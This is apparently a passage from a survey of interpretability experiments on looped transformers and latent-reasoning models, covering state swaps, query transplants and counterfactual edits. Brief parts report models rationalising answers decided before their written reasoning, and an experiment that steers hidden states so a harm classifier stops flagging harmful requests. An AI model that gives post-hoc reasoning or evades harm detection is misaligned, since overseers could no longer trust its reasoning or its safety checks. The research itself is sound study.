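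Even so, the trace may not be a step toward the answer. The intermediate has the same last digit as the answer plus c. For Maya, 7 + 3 = 10, which ends in 0, as 60 does. A state that held the finished answer mixed with a copy of c would therefore look the same to any probe. The operation test also found no running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, although it would probably have detected a trace as strong as the later one. Replacing the whole state over the end of that sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of pairs, while replacing b's own token changed it in 91%. Ouro apparently reads b from its own token later, when b is needed.

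To test whether Ouro uses the trace, the study clamped the directions for a + b at the end of loops 1, 2 and 3. This changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Repeating the clamp matters because later loops undid a single replacement after loop 1, even when it targeted the answer.

Under Shalev Merin's preregistered rule, the value counted as "not used" because clamping a − b had a larger effect than this 4%. Later work on the small transformers showed that this comparison is weak, because the directions for the opposite operation can move the answer about as often even when the model uses the value. Compared with random directions alone, the gain is 3.9 points, which falls between the limits for "unused" and "used", so whether Ouro uses the value remains unresolved.

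The clamp changed 4% of Ouro's answers. We would expect far more to change if Ouro simply subtracted c from a stored a + b, as Model A added 5 to its stored product. In the small transformers, a clamp of the same form changed 44–98% of answers even after the researcher degraded the clamp's training data to match Ouro's faint signal. But those models still held the value strongly, and the degraded data made only the measurement faint. The clamp would also miss a value that Ouro stores at another position or in another form. The evidence on looped models here comes from one researcher's study of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which tracked single digits in one kind of two-step problem. The researcher did some of the analyses after the results were known.

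### Do models compute the steps before writing them?

A similar question arises for written reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) conclude that language models work out intermediate results only as they write them. They tested nine ordinary models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out each step, including "B = 5", before answering 6.

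In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on any state before the written reasoning recovered B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. Once the model was writing its reasoning, both figures rose to nearly 100%. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only once a probe's accuracy passes 90%. When they patched in states from other problems, patches in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while patches in the question had little effect. They infer that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation.

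The 90% rule can miss values that are present. When Shalev Merin repeated the experiment, the same kind of probe at the end of the question recovered the first digit in B's equation only 59% of the time, although minimal pairs recovered it every time. The rule would therefore count the digit as not yet present, even though the model had just read it.

The patches in the question are also hard to interpret, because the written reasoning repeats "B = 2 + 3" and the model can compute B from that copy whether or not it had already done so. The retest therefore included a shorter format in which the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6". Replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation in the question changed the written B in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the directions for the copied digit. Clamping B's directions changed the written B in 30% of pairs when those directions overlapped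 with the ones for the copied digit, and in 2% when they didn't. The written step evidently relied on the digit from the question, though this doesn't rule out that the model also computed B early and didn't use it.

The retest is more informative about direct answers, which Qwen2.5-7B got right on 69% of problems. It used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2" and "A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2", which both give 6. If the model carried B forward as a separate value, transplanting the second problem's B into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state, at every layer, at all five positions between B's equation and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when the state was replaced at the token of the digit that differed.

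This is good evidence that the model doesn't carry B forward separately, and it supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. But because the answers in each pair are equal, the test can't show whether the model carries forward a finished answer. With pairs whose answers differed, the same replacement produced the partner's answer about 8% of the time, mostly through the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore begin forming its answer slightly early, though copies of the inputs held at that position would have the same effect.

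On other tasks, models seem to settle on an answer before they write. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five ordinary models just before they began their written reasoning. The probes predicted the eventual answer with a ROC AUC of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. This fits the arithmetic results, since a model is more likely to need the text when it can't reach the answer directly.

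Cox and colleagues also pushed the states along the probe's direction, which flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, a model then supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. But they applied the push at every token the model wrote, so the experiment shows that this direction can control the answer during the reasoning, but not that the state before the first written word had already fixed the answer.

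## Replacing or freezing the state between loops

When Shalev Merin clamped Ouro's faint intermediate sum, about 4% of answers changed as predicted, which left open whether Ouro uses the sum. Small models allow cleaner tests because researchers can train them on tasks where every step is known, then replace one step and predict exactly how the rest of the run should change.

### Two designs trained on known steps

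*Beyond the Training Horizon*, by Liang, Jin and Pan, compares two looped designs, each with a three-layer block. MR-Loop (for "matched recurrence") starts from zeros and adds the embedded input e to its state in every loop:

h(0) = 0, h(t+1) = B(h(t) + e)

MR-Loop is a re-read loop, like Huginn. It runs one loop for every input token and gives its answer at a marker token placed after the input. DR-Loop ("decoupled recurrence") is a carry loop, which takes in the input only once, as Ouro does. In training, it ran a random number of loops between two and eight, regardless of the input's length. It gives its answer at a padding position at the end. The two models also differ in normalisation and other details, so re-reading may not explain every difference between them.

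All three families of tasks start with a value and apply a list of operations to it in order:

- In polynomial iteration, each step multiplies the current number by a new multiplier, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus.
- In finite-state composition, each step uses one of 8 or 16 lookup tables to turn the current state into another.
- In knowledge-graph traversal, each step follows a relation from one entity to another. The prompt contains only the starting entity and the relations, so the model has to store the facts in its weights.

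The researchers trained both designs on final answers only. Training inputs had at most 11 operations, and some test inputs had 29. Most of the interventions use the knowledge graph.

The two designs learned to keep intermediate results in different places. MR-Loop holds the current entity at the marker, where the logit lens found the correct entity after every loop tested. The marker's attention moves along the list by one relation per loop. DR-Loop spreads the entities along the sequence, so the entity reached after five relations appears at the position of the fifth relation. The position of the newest entity moves forward by one or two per loop.

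### One swap, step by step

Suppose MR-Loop has to find the boss of the neighbour of Ann's teacher. This run is the recipient. A second run, the donor, starts from Eve and follows other relations. Just before the second loop, the experimenter replaces the recipient's state at the marker with the donor's.

| Run | After loop 1 | After loop 2 | After loop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unaltered | Ben (Ann's teacher) | Cal (Ben's neighbour) | Dan (Cal's boss) |
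| Donor | Fay (Eve's doctor) | Gus (Fay's landlord) | Hal (Gus's cousin) |
| Recipient after the swap | Fay replaces Ben | Ivy (Fay's neighbour) | Joe (Ivy's boss) |

If the marker holds the current entity and the relation tokens supply the operation, the altered run should reach Ivy and then answer Joe. Neither name appears in the original runs. An answer of Cal would mean that the swap had no effect, and an answer of Gus would mean that it had also carried over the donor's next step.

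In the real experiment, the researchers checked the entity immediately after the swap. On 20-token inputs, it matched the prediction in every case at hop 5 and in 95.2% of cases at hop 14, which is beyond the training range. The recipient's original entity never appeared. MR-Loop thus behaves like Model A, which adds 5 to whatever product its state holds.

Other swaps changed which relation the model applied. A relation's state changes once the model has used it, and the researchers call it live before use and consumed after. They replaced the state of the relation due at hop 14 with the state it would normally have two loops later. The share of correct hops fell from 93.8% to 9.4%, although the relation was still in the input.

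When the model made errors, its attention moved to the following relation, as if it had already applied the one due. In a closely related test at the same depth, the model in 54 of 58 cases gave exactly the entity that skipping one relation would produce. In the example, it would go from Ben straight to Ben's boss.

The researchers then computed the average difference between live and consumed states at earlier positions. Adding this average to the consumed state restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length left accuracy at 9.4%.

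For DR-Loop, the donor had a different starting entity but the same 14 relations. The researchers replaced the state at position 5 and kept the replacement there for the remaining loops. The model gave the predicted final answer in 47 of 64 cases (73.4%) and the original answer in 8. Without the swap, it answered 85.9% of these questions correctly. In two more DR-Loop models trained on other graphs, the same swap produced the predicted answer in 51.6% and 50.0% of cases.

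Because the relations match, the predicted answer is also the donor's own answer, but the swap can't have carried over a finished result. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at position 5 contains nothing about relations 6 to 14, and the recipient had to apply them itself.

The permutation-traversal study, *Inside the Loop*, used a swap that is harder to interpret. Its prompts list the edges of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and ask which node lies a given number of hops from a start. In one example, the recipient starts at node 3 and should reach node 9 in four hops, while the donor starts at node 0 and should reach node 7. When the researchers copied the donor's state into the recipient after the second loop, the recipient answered 7. In six-hop tests of models with a four-layer block, two of the three main runs always gave the donor's answer for swaps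 from the second loop onwards, and the third always did for swaps from the sixth loop onwards.

The copied positions come after the whole prompt, so they could hold the donor's starting node, its current node or its finished answer, and all three would lead to 7. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used donors whose edges differed from the recipient's. If the state holds only a current node, the model should continue from that node along the recipient's edges. The model gave the resulting answer more often than chance in only one of five runs, where it did so 19% of the time.

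In both studies, the state controls the answer, but only *Beyond the Training Horizon* shows a model applying its own next step to a transplanted value. The tasks may explain the difference. MR-Loop's facts are in its weights and are the same for donor and recipient. The states in *Inside the Loop* may also contain some of the donor's edges, which would conflict with the recipient's prompt.

### A readable value that the model can't use

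In DR-Loop, an entity's state can stay readable after it has stopped being useful. The researchers copied the state that held the second entity to a later position, where the model should apply the next relation to it. When they copied the state as soon as the entity became readable, the predicted next entity reached a probability of 0.650. When they copied the state from five loops later, that probability was only 0.038, although the logit lens identified the second entity in 96.9% of these later states.

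As with the consumed relations, the researchers could repair an aged state by adding the average difference between fresh and aged states, which raised the probability to 0.698. Subtracting that difference from a fresh state lowered the probability to 0.031. The result also depended on the state of the receiving position. When the researchers reset that position to its state before the first loop, a fresh entity led to the predicted next entity with a probability of only 0.057.

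A readout therefore can't show whether the model is still using a value. A failed swap doesn't prove that the model never uses the value either, because the copy may have come from the wrong loop. Values can also disappear after use. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports that in ten models trained only on final answers, swapping a single state, at the eighth position in the eighth loop, made the rest of the run continue from the donor's value. The models computed the intermediate answers exactly but did not keep them, so a readout after the last loop would miss most of the steps.

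Re-reading the input offers limited protection against damage. MR-Loop receives the input in every loop but hardly ever recovers from its own mistakes. On 20-token inputs, 21 of 64 runs made an error before the last two loops. None of these 21 returned to the correct path and stayed on it, and only one gave the right final answer.

MR-Loop's final accuracy fell to 1.6% on 30-token inputs. The researchers replaced the state at the marker with the state from a shorter prompt that shared the first 19 relations. This raised accuracy on the next hop from 5.5% to 83.6%, averaged over hops 12 to 19. The model could therefore still use the relations, and most of the error came from the state that carried the entity.

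### Right answers without every step

Both designs can also answer correctly when most of the expected steps can't be read from their states. This happened with MR-Loop on polynomial iteration with modulus 50, where the logit lens recovered the early values weakly and became accurate only near the end. It also happened with DR-Loop on finite-state composition with 16 states and eight lookup tables, half of them reversible.

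Some operations give the same result for different values, which allows a shortcut. Suppose the modulus is 50 and the last two multipliers are 25 and 2. Multiplying by 25 and adding 1 turns every even number into 1 and every odd number into 26. Multiplying by 2 and adding 1 then turns both into 3, since 53 leaves a remainder of 3. A model that detects this ending can therefore answer 3 without computing any of the earlier values. If the list ended after the 25, the answer would depend only on whether the previous number was odd or even.

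A prime modulus rules out this shortcut as long as no multiplier is zero. Every operation is then reversible, so two different values always lead to different answers. The relations in the knowledge graph are reversible too. MR-Loop's intermediate values were easy to read for the knowledge graph and for modulus 11, which fits this explanation. MR-Loop worked on longer inputs for all five composite moduli tested but failed for the primes 19 and 29, which suggests that tasks with shortcuts are easier to extend to longer inputs.

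However, the researchers inferred the shortcut from the structure of the tasks and from what the logit lens could read, without directly observing a model take it. If a swap changes only an early value, its effect on the final answer can't show whether the model takes the shortcut. When the list ends in 25 and 2, replacing an early 7 with 12 leaves the correct answer at 3, even for a model that computes every step. The experimenter would have to check whether the swap changes the values just after the replaced one.

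Missing steps can also have another cause, as in the run in *Inside the Loop* that answered eight-hop questions without readable middle hops. Its task is a permutation, so no two nodes lead to the same next node, and the model couldn't have discarded the differences between them. It may have taken several hops at a time, stored the nodes in a form that linear probes can't read, or kept them at positions the probes didn't cover.

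### Changing what Ouro looks for

Pretrained models are harder to test because no one knows in advance which steps they take or where those steps occur. The effect of a change may also fade before it reaches the answer. Wang and Reid found that after a patch in loop 2 only, later loops derived the replaced content again from the context and partly restored the original answer. Ouro does not re-read its input, but the states at other token positions can still supply that context.

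*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) tested the parts of attention separately, which avoided having to find a particular value in the state. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of the available tokens. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head takes in. Ouro uses the same weights in every loop, so a query from loop 3 can be used in the same layer and head in loop 1.

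The prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". A two-hop question asks what colour is in Bob's box. The smaller Ouro ranked the right colour first among the four candidates for 58.3% of these questions after one loop and 93.8% after three. The larger Ouro rose from 65.3% to 99.5%. Both models could already answer at least 95.5% of the matching one-hop questions after the first loop, so they evidently had access to the separate facts, and the later loops mainly helped to combine them.

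To find out which updates the improvement needs, Mu and Wang let the first loop run normally and then froze one part of attention at its loop-1 value. They measured the share of the improvement that survived:

ρ = (accuracy after loop 3 with the freeze − accuracy after loop 1) / (normal accuracy after loop 3 − accuracy after loop 1)

A ρ of 1 means that the freeze did not lower accuracy, a ρ of 0 means that it removed all of the improvement over loop 1, and a negative ρ means that accuracy fell below its loop-1 level. For example, freezing the smaller model's query gives a ρ of −0.12, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%.

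| Part held at its loop-1 value | ρ, smaller Ouro | ρ, larger Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the last prompt position | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Keys of the two relevant facts | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Values of the two relevant facts | 0.01 | −0.62 |
| The same parts at irrelevant positions | 0.96–1.04 | 0.98–0.99 |

The improvement therefore depends on updates to both the query and the facts' values. Updating the query also helps with simpler lookups, at least in the smaller model. Mu and Wang compared each two-hop question with one that names the box, such as "What color is in box D which Bob has?" Freezing the query lowered the smaller model's score by 38.2 points on the two-hop questions and 21.2 points on the questions that name the box. The larger model's score fell by 35.0 and 4.8 points, respectively.

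In the reverse experiment, Mu and Wang copied the queries at the last prompt position from loop 3 into loop 1, leaving the keys and values at every earlier position unchanged. They tested questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. The copied queries corrected 89.8% of them in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger. Queries from another question corrected 23.7% and 20.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

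Copying the later keys and values of the relevant facts instead corrected only 26.2% and 33.2%. This is consistent with the freezes, in which the values mattered a great deal, because the freezes test whether an update is necessary, while the transplants test whether it is sufficient. The model may need updated values to build the right query in an ordinary run, but not once the experimenter supplies that query. Mu and Wang raise this possibility but didn't test it.

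### What the transplanted queries carry

The transplanted queries could carry the answer itself. Mu and Wang checked this using donor prompts with a question about the same person in a different scene. Suppose that in the recipient's prompt Bob has box A, which contains red, while box D contains blue. In the donor's prompt Bob has box D, which contains green. The recipient's line in the same position as the donor's "Box D contains green" mentions yellow. Each colour the recipient might give then has a different explanation.

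| Answer | What it would suggest | Smaller Ouro | Larger Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | The swap had no effect | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Blue | The queries direct the model to box D | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Green | The queries carry the donor's answer | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Yellow | The queries direct the model to a line in the prompt | 26.2% | 34.8% |

Blue is the most common answer, even though it is wrong in both original prompts. This is good evidence that the queries often carry the intermediate result, the box, in a form the first loop can use. But the queries produce blue less than half the time, and in the larger model many answers follow the line's position instead.

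These results suggest that the first loop makes the individual facts available and later loops change the queries at the last position. The results don't show when the model works out that Bob has box D. The transplant supplies a separate query for each of the 24 or 48 layers, and the model may already have identified the box by the upper layers of loop 3. In that case, the first loop could use the result without having computed it.

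The evidence for this finding is also limited. When its answer isn't restricted to the four colours, the smaller Ouro names no colour after one loop, with or without the transplant, so the transplant only changes how the model ranks the candidates. The larger model did write the correct colour for 89.6% of the questions tested this way.

On natural two-hop questions based on encyclopedia passages, the transplant corrected 33.6% of the larger model's early errors, while transplanting queries from another question corrected 19.4%. The smaller model showed no clear benefit, with rates of 7.4% and 6.3%, although looping raised its accuracy from 78.3% to 93.3%. A crossed swap on natural text did not redirect the larger model either. The model gave the answer that matched the donor's intermediate entity on 27.7% of pairs, compared with 26.2% when the queries came from an unrelated question.

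*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* distinguishes where a model retrieves information from what it retrieves. The researchers fine-tuned the larger Ouro model on stories in which people pass a letter along, and trained an extra linear layer to adjust the state between loops. In their test, C passes the letter to D in the donor's story and to E in the recipient's. The recipient's question normally leads to a different person, B.

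The researchers first copied only the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token contributes. This should make the recipient look up C in its own story and answer E, which it did in 71.1% of 256 pairs. When they copied the attention heads' whole output, including the content retrieved from the donor's story, the answer was D in 93.8%. Neither original run would answer E, so the first result is strong evidence that attention selects the fact and the recipient's own values supply its content. However, the experiment used an Ouro model with extra training on this one task, and the original model may not work the same way.

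### What the cache result does not show

Zhu and colleagues carried out a kind of freeze on a much larger scale by making Ouro's four loops share one cache for the generated text. They tried using the last loop's cache, the first loop's, and an average of all four.

| Cache for generated text | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92% | 82.40% |
| First loop only | 18.73% | 8.43% |
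| Last loop only | 78.85% | 80.40% |
| Average of the four | 78.73% | 78.52% |

The model still ran all four loops for every token, and the last loop's keys and values depend on the three loops before it. The test changed what one token can read from another, but did not alter any intermediate value. It therefore doesn't show that only the last loop's state matters.

The collapse with the first loop's cache also doesn't show that the first loop contains no useful steps. Loops 2 to 4 normally read keys and values from their own loop, so they may have been unable to use the first loop's, even if those held the right information. Small errors also add up over a long solution. If a solution has 140 tokens and the wrong cache gives each token a 1% chance of a mistake that makes the answer wrong, that alone would reduce accuracy from 79% to about 19%.

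The result does support the claim that later loops improve the information a token provides to the tokens after it. This agrees with Mu and Wang's experiments. When they froze the keys and values at every position except the last in their loop-1 state, the smaller model kept only 35% of its two-hop improvement and the larger kept none.

### States the model never visits

Every experiment here combines pieces of different runs, so the model may end up in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states arise easily, even when both runs are normal.

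Suppose the natural states for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 1). A patch that takes the first number from the donor and the second from the recipient produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

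Such a difference can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. But the patch may activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The model could then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason, or change in a way that the experiment doesn't measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often such pathways matter in practice.

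In a looped model, the altered state passes through the same block repeatedly, which gives a mismatch more chances to spread. DR-Loop was very sensitive to timing. When the researchers gave one position the state it would normally have at the end of the same loop, the peak probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.777 to 0.040. The model produces that state itself for the same input and position, but here it arrived one loop early.

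The freezes in Ouro have a similar problem. In a second run of the experiment on the larger model, freezing only the facts' values gave a ρ of −0.65. Freezing their keys as well gave 0.41, even though this removed more of the later loops' work. Much of the damage from freezing only the values evidently came from combining old values with new keys, so that test exaggerates how much the model depends on the updates. The smaller model did not show this difference. Random noise is a poor guide to this risk, because Ouro's answers withstood moderate amounts of it.

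The simplest way to answer the objection is to make an equally large change that should have no effect. The random vector in MR-Loop and the freezes at irrelevant positions in Ouro were changes of this kind, and they show that the size of a change doesn't explain its effect. These controls can't rule out a hidden pathway, because a random change may miss it.

A more demanding control uses a donor that reached the same value by another route. If the patch carries only the value, the answer should stay the same. For DR-Loop, the probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.745 without a patch to 0.344 with a patch from such a donor, and to 0.038 with a patch from a donor with a different entity. The entity clearly matters, but copying the whole state lowers the probability considerably even when the entity is the same.

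Replacing a smaller part of the state worked much better. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a released model with a four-layer block and six loops, on chains of ten facts stored in its weights. They used a probe to find the part of the state that represents the current entity, and replaced only that part at a single position. Substituting a different entity redirected the next steps and the final answer. When the replacement came from a run that had reached the same entity through other relations, and the remaining relations matched, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases.

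This control shows that the patch carries almost no answer-relevant information about the donor's earlier path. It is weaker evidence about patches that insert a different entity. If both runs hold the same entity, the replaced part is probably almost identical in both, so the patched state stays close to a natural one. Inserting a different entity moves the patched state further from a natural one.

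The best protection is a prediction that is unlikely to come true by accident. A damaged model would rarely name Fay's neighbour after a swap that brought in Fay, or E after a change to its attention alone. To explain those results, a hidden pathway would have to apply the recipient's next relation or read the recipient's story, just as the proposed mechanism does. Mu and Wang's crossed swap tests the same kind of prediction on the original Ouro models, but the prediction came true less than half the time. They acknowledge that their patched states are hybrids the model never produces, and that their controls don't measure how far those states are from natural ones.

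## Removing, swapping and editing latent tokens

Coconut and CODI are easier to experiment on than Ouro or Huginn because each latent token has its own position in the sequence. A researcher can delete a token, overwrite it or insert one from another question without changing the rest of the input. These experiments test how much a model depends on reasoning it doesn't write out, though the results may not apply to loop states.

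Researchers mainly use three tests. The first two, which are also used on loop states, are overwriting the latent tokens and swapping in tokens that the model computed for another question. In the third, a counterfactual edit, researchers change the question instead of the tokens, so that the correct answer changes. For example, if the 3 in 3 × 4 + 5 becomes a 2, the answer should fall from 17 to 13. Overwriting and swapping test the latent tokens themselves, while an edit tests the whole model. The model could answer the edited question correctly without using latent tokens, by working out the answer in its layers as it reads the question.

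### Answering without latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended latent reasoning early by inserting the end marker after zero to five tokens instead of the usual six. They tested Coconut and CODI on GSM8K problems and on two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA question lists rules about invented categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. Answering it requires following three to six links through the rules. Hao and colleagues had argued that Coconut uses its latent tokens to explore many paths at once on this task, in a breadth-first search that covers every category one link away, then every category two links away, and so on.

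On both logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it before their answers settled.

Yet Coconut, built on GPT-2, scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. To find the source of this gap, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways: directly, after latent tokens, and after written reasoning. When all three modes shared the same training, latent tokens gave Coconut no advantage over direct answers on either logic dataset, and the difference for CODI was at most 0.4 points. The original advantage therefore came from training on worked solutions, not from the extra computation before the answer.

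Dilgren and Wiegreffe also reinterpret part of the evidence for search, Hao and colleagues' finding that the first latent token gives most of its probability to one category and some to others. They say the leading category is the model's final answer, so the readout shows an early decision more than a search in progress. They accept that small models trained from scratch to use latent tokens may search, because other researchers have found this in two-layer models. Coconut, however, normally starts from a pretrained model.

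Arithmetic gives a different result. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed every latent token from four GPT-2 models, two of which are controls. One control is a Coconut variant that uses a randomly chosen stage of the curriculum, instead of the current one, for 30% of its training examples. The other follows Coconut's curriculum but has no feedback, because its extra tokens are learned vectors that are the same for every question.

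| Model | ProsQA, with tokens | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with tokens | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Much of Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% when its latent tokens were removed may reflect a lack of training in answering directly, rather than dependence on latent reasoning. In its last training stage, Coconut always had latent tokens before the answer, so a prompt without them is unfamiliar. Its 7.7% is also well below the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's direct-answer GPT-2 model reached on GSM8K, so removing the tokens must have done more than take away some reasoning. In the models trained on all three ways of answering, GSM8K accuracy with latent tokens ranged from 5.9 points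 above direct answering to 2.4 points below it.

The mixed-stage model even improved on GSM8K without its latent tokens. Coconut's first training stage uses full written solutions, so this model may have gone back to writing out its reasoning. That would also explain why its accuracy of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its reasoning.

Li and colleagues zeroed one latent token at a time. In several models, this changed around 10–20% of answers or more on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Zeroing the middle tokens often had the largest effect. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones. If zeroing a token changes few answers, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores it, because the other five tokens remain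 and may hold the same information.

They also measured how far a change to one step shifted the answer probabilities at each later step. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early token to the last. This pattern is consistent with sound reasoning. For example, one GSM8K problem asks how long Carmen spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The model needs the 30 minutes for crosswords only in the final sum, so a token that holds the 30 need not affect one that computes the 40 minutes for sudokus.

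### Readable steps with and without feedback

On problems like Carmen's, latent tokens often contain the expected numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched backwards from the answer for every number in a valid chain, looking among the top ten decoded tokens at each position. They found a complete chain for 65–93% of right answers. For comparison, they tried five random chains from other problems of the same length, and the best of the five turned up only 2–8% of the time. However, the 65–93% includes chains with numbers taken directly from the question. When every number had to come from the latent tokens, the rate fell to 8–17% in three of the four models, which mostly store results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

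A second method doesn't need a known solution. It starts with a calculation that could explain a decoded number, then changes one of that calculation's inputs in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes to match. If Carmen solves four crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to 460 problems whose numbers were easy to track, making three checks for each step. For Coconut built on GPT-2, every step of a complete chain passed at least one check in 93% of correctly answered problems, and every step passed all three in 67%.

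This is better evidence than a match with a solution, because it shows that the decoded values change with the question as the values in a calculation would. But it doesn't show that the answer depends on those values, since Model B would pass too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational.

Aswal and colleagues show that a readable pattern can be weak evidence of its cause. In Coconut on ProsQA, the probability of categories that lead to the answer rises and becomes more concentrated with each latent token. The model with fixed tokens showed the same pattern, although it feeds nothing back. The mixed-stage model does use feedback but showed the opposite, with probabilities worsening at greater depth.

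In arithmetic, the fixed tokens contained correct intermediate values more often than CODI's tokens did. Yet removing the tokens lowered the fixed-token model's accuracy by only 5.0 points, compared with 16.2 for CODI. In every model, the order of the tokens also matched the order of the steps much less closely for later steps.

These controls show that the patterns can arise without feedback, but the patterns may still reflect real computation. The fixed-token model can process the question in its layers at each extra position, and training on the same curriculum may have taught it to compute the same values there.

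The same hidden states can lead to different conclusions depending on how they are tested. Li and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently in different runs. When they scored the two answers in the usual answer format, the choice seemed settled from the first latent token. But when they inserted each state into a separate test prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the last token.

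### Tokens from another question

Swapping avoids some of the problems of removal because the model still receives latent tokens that it produced itself. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent tokens between MMLU questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five latent tokens per question. For comparison, they also swapped the written reasoning of matching models.

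| Base model | Answers changed, written reasoning | Answers changed, latent tokens | Latent accuracy before swap | Latent accuracy after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1% | 7.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.3% | 11.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.9% | 23.1% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders, but they trained these models to use latent tokens on PrOntoQA and then ran the swaps on MMLU. That training didn't teach the models to store anything useful about an MMLU question in a latent token, and Coconut can answer even PrOntoQA questions without latent tokens. The swaps are good evidence that latent reasoning learned on one kind of question doesn't transfer to another, but they provide little evidence about tasks the models trained on.

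In their other main test, they trained a probe to separate harmful requests from safe ones, then pushed hidden states in a direction that would stop the probe from classifying a request as harmful. Changing the states of written reasoning tokens produced the intended change in behaviour for 50.0% of requests in Llama 3 and 57.9% in Llama 2, compared with 5.0% and 0% for latent tokens. In Qwen the rates were closer, at 11.9% for written tokens and 9.6% for latent tokens. A written chain is usually much longer than five tokens, so the experiment changed far more of the model's input in the written case. It also tested whether latent tokens can carry a judgement about harm, rather than a step in a calculation.

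Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained it on multi-hop questions with an added passage that hinted at the right answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when a test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. But any model might learn to rely on such a useful hint. The errors did rise sharply in the second round of training, when latent tokens first appeared, but by then the model had also seen the hints for longer. Training a model on the same data with written reasoning throughout would have shown whether the latent tokens were responsible.

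### Editing the question

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether these models follow the required steps. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, they edited ProsQA questions to change the correct answer and tracked the models throughout training.

Suppose Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, and the question asks whether Tom is a zhorpus or a jelpus. Changing only the last rule, to "Every wumpus is a jelpus", makes jelpus the correct answer. A model that follows the links should change its answer.

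For each question, Jin and colleagues first tried redirecting the last link of the known path. If that failed, they tried other links whose removal would cut off the original answer. A search program accepted an edit only if the original answer became unreachable and the alternative became reachable. This procedure found an acceptable edit for 405 of the 500 test questions. In the other 95, a second path always kept the original answer reachable.

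Counterfactual responsiveness is the chance that a model follows the edit, given that it answered the original question correctly. If A is the original answer and B the new one,

responsiveness = P(model answers B after the edit | model answered A before it).

The condition matters because the models differ in accuracy. The model that wrote out its reasoning got 306 of the 405 original questions right and followed the edit on 222 of those, a responsiveness of 0.725. Coconut got 391 right but followed the edit on only 65 of those, a responsiveness of 0.166. CODI's responsiveness was 0.038, close to the 0.003 of a model trained to answer directly.

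So the most accurate model usually kept its original answer when the facts no longer supported it. Whatever cue it uses to choose between the two categories evidently survives most edits. To check whether the edits confused the model, Jin and colleagues edited 345 of the same questions in a different way that left the answer unchanged. Late in training, Coconut answered 96.8% of these correctly, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer. General confusion therefore can't explain the low score, although a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the answer stays the same.

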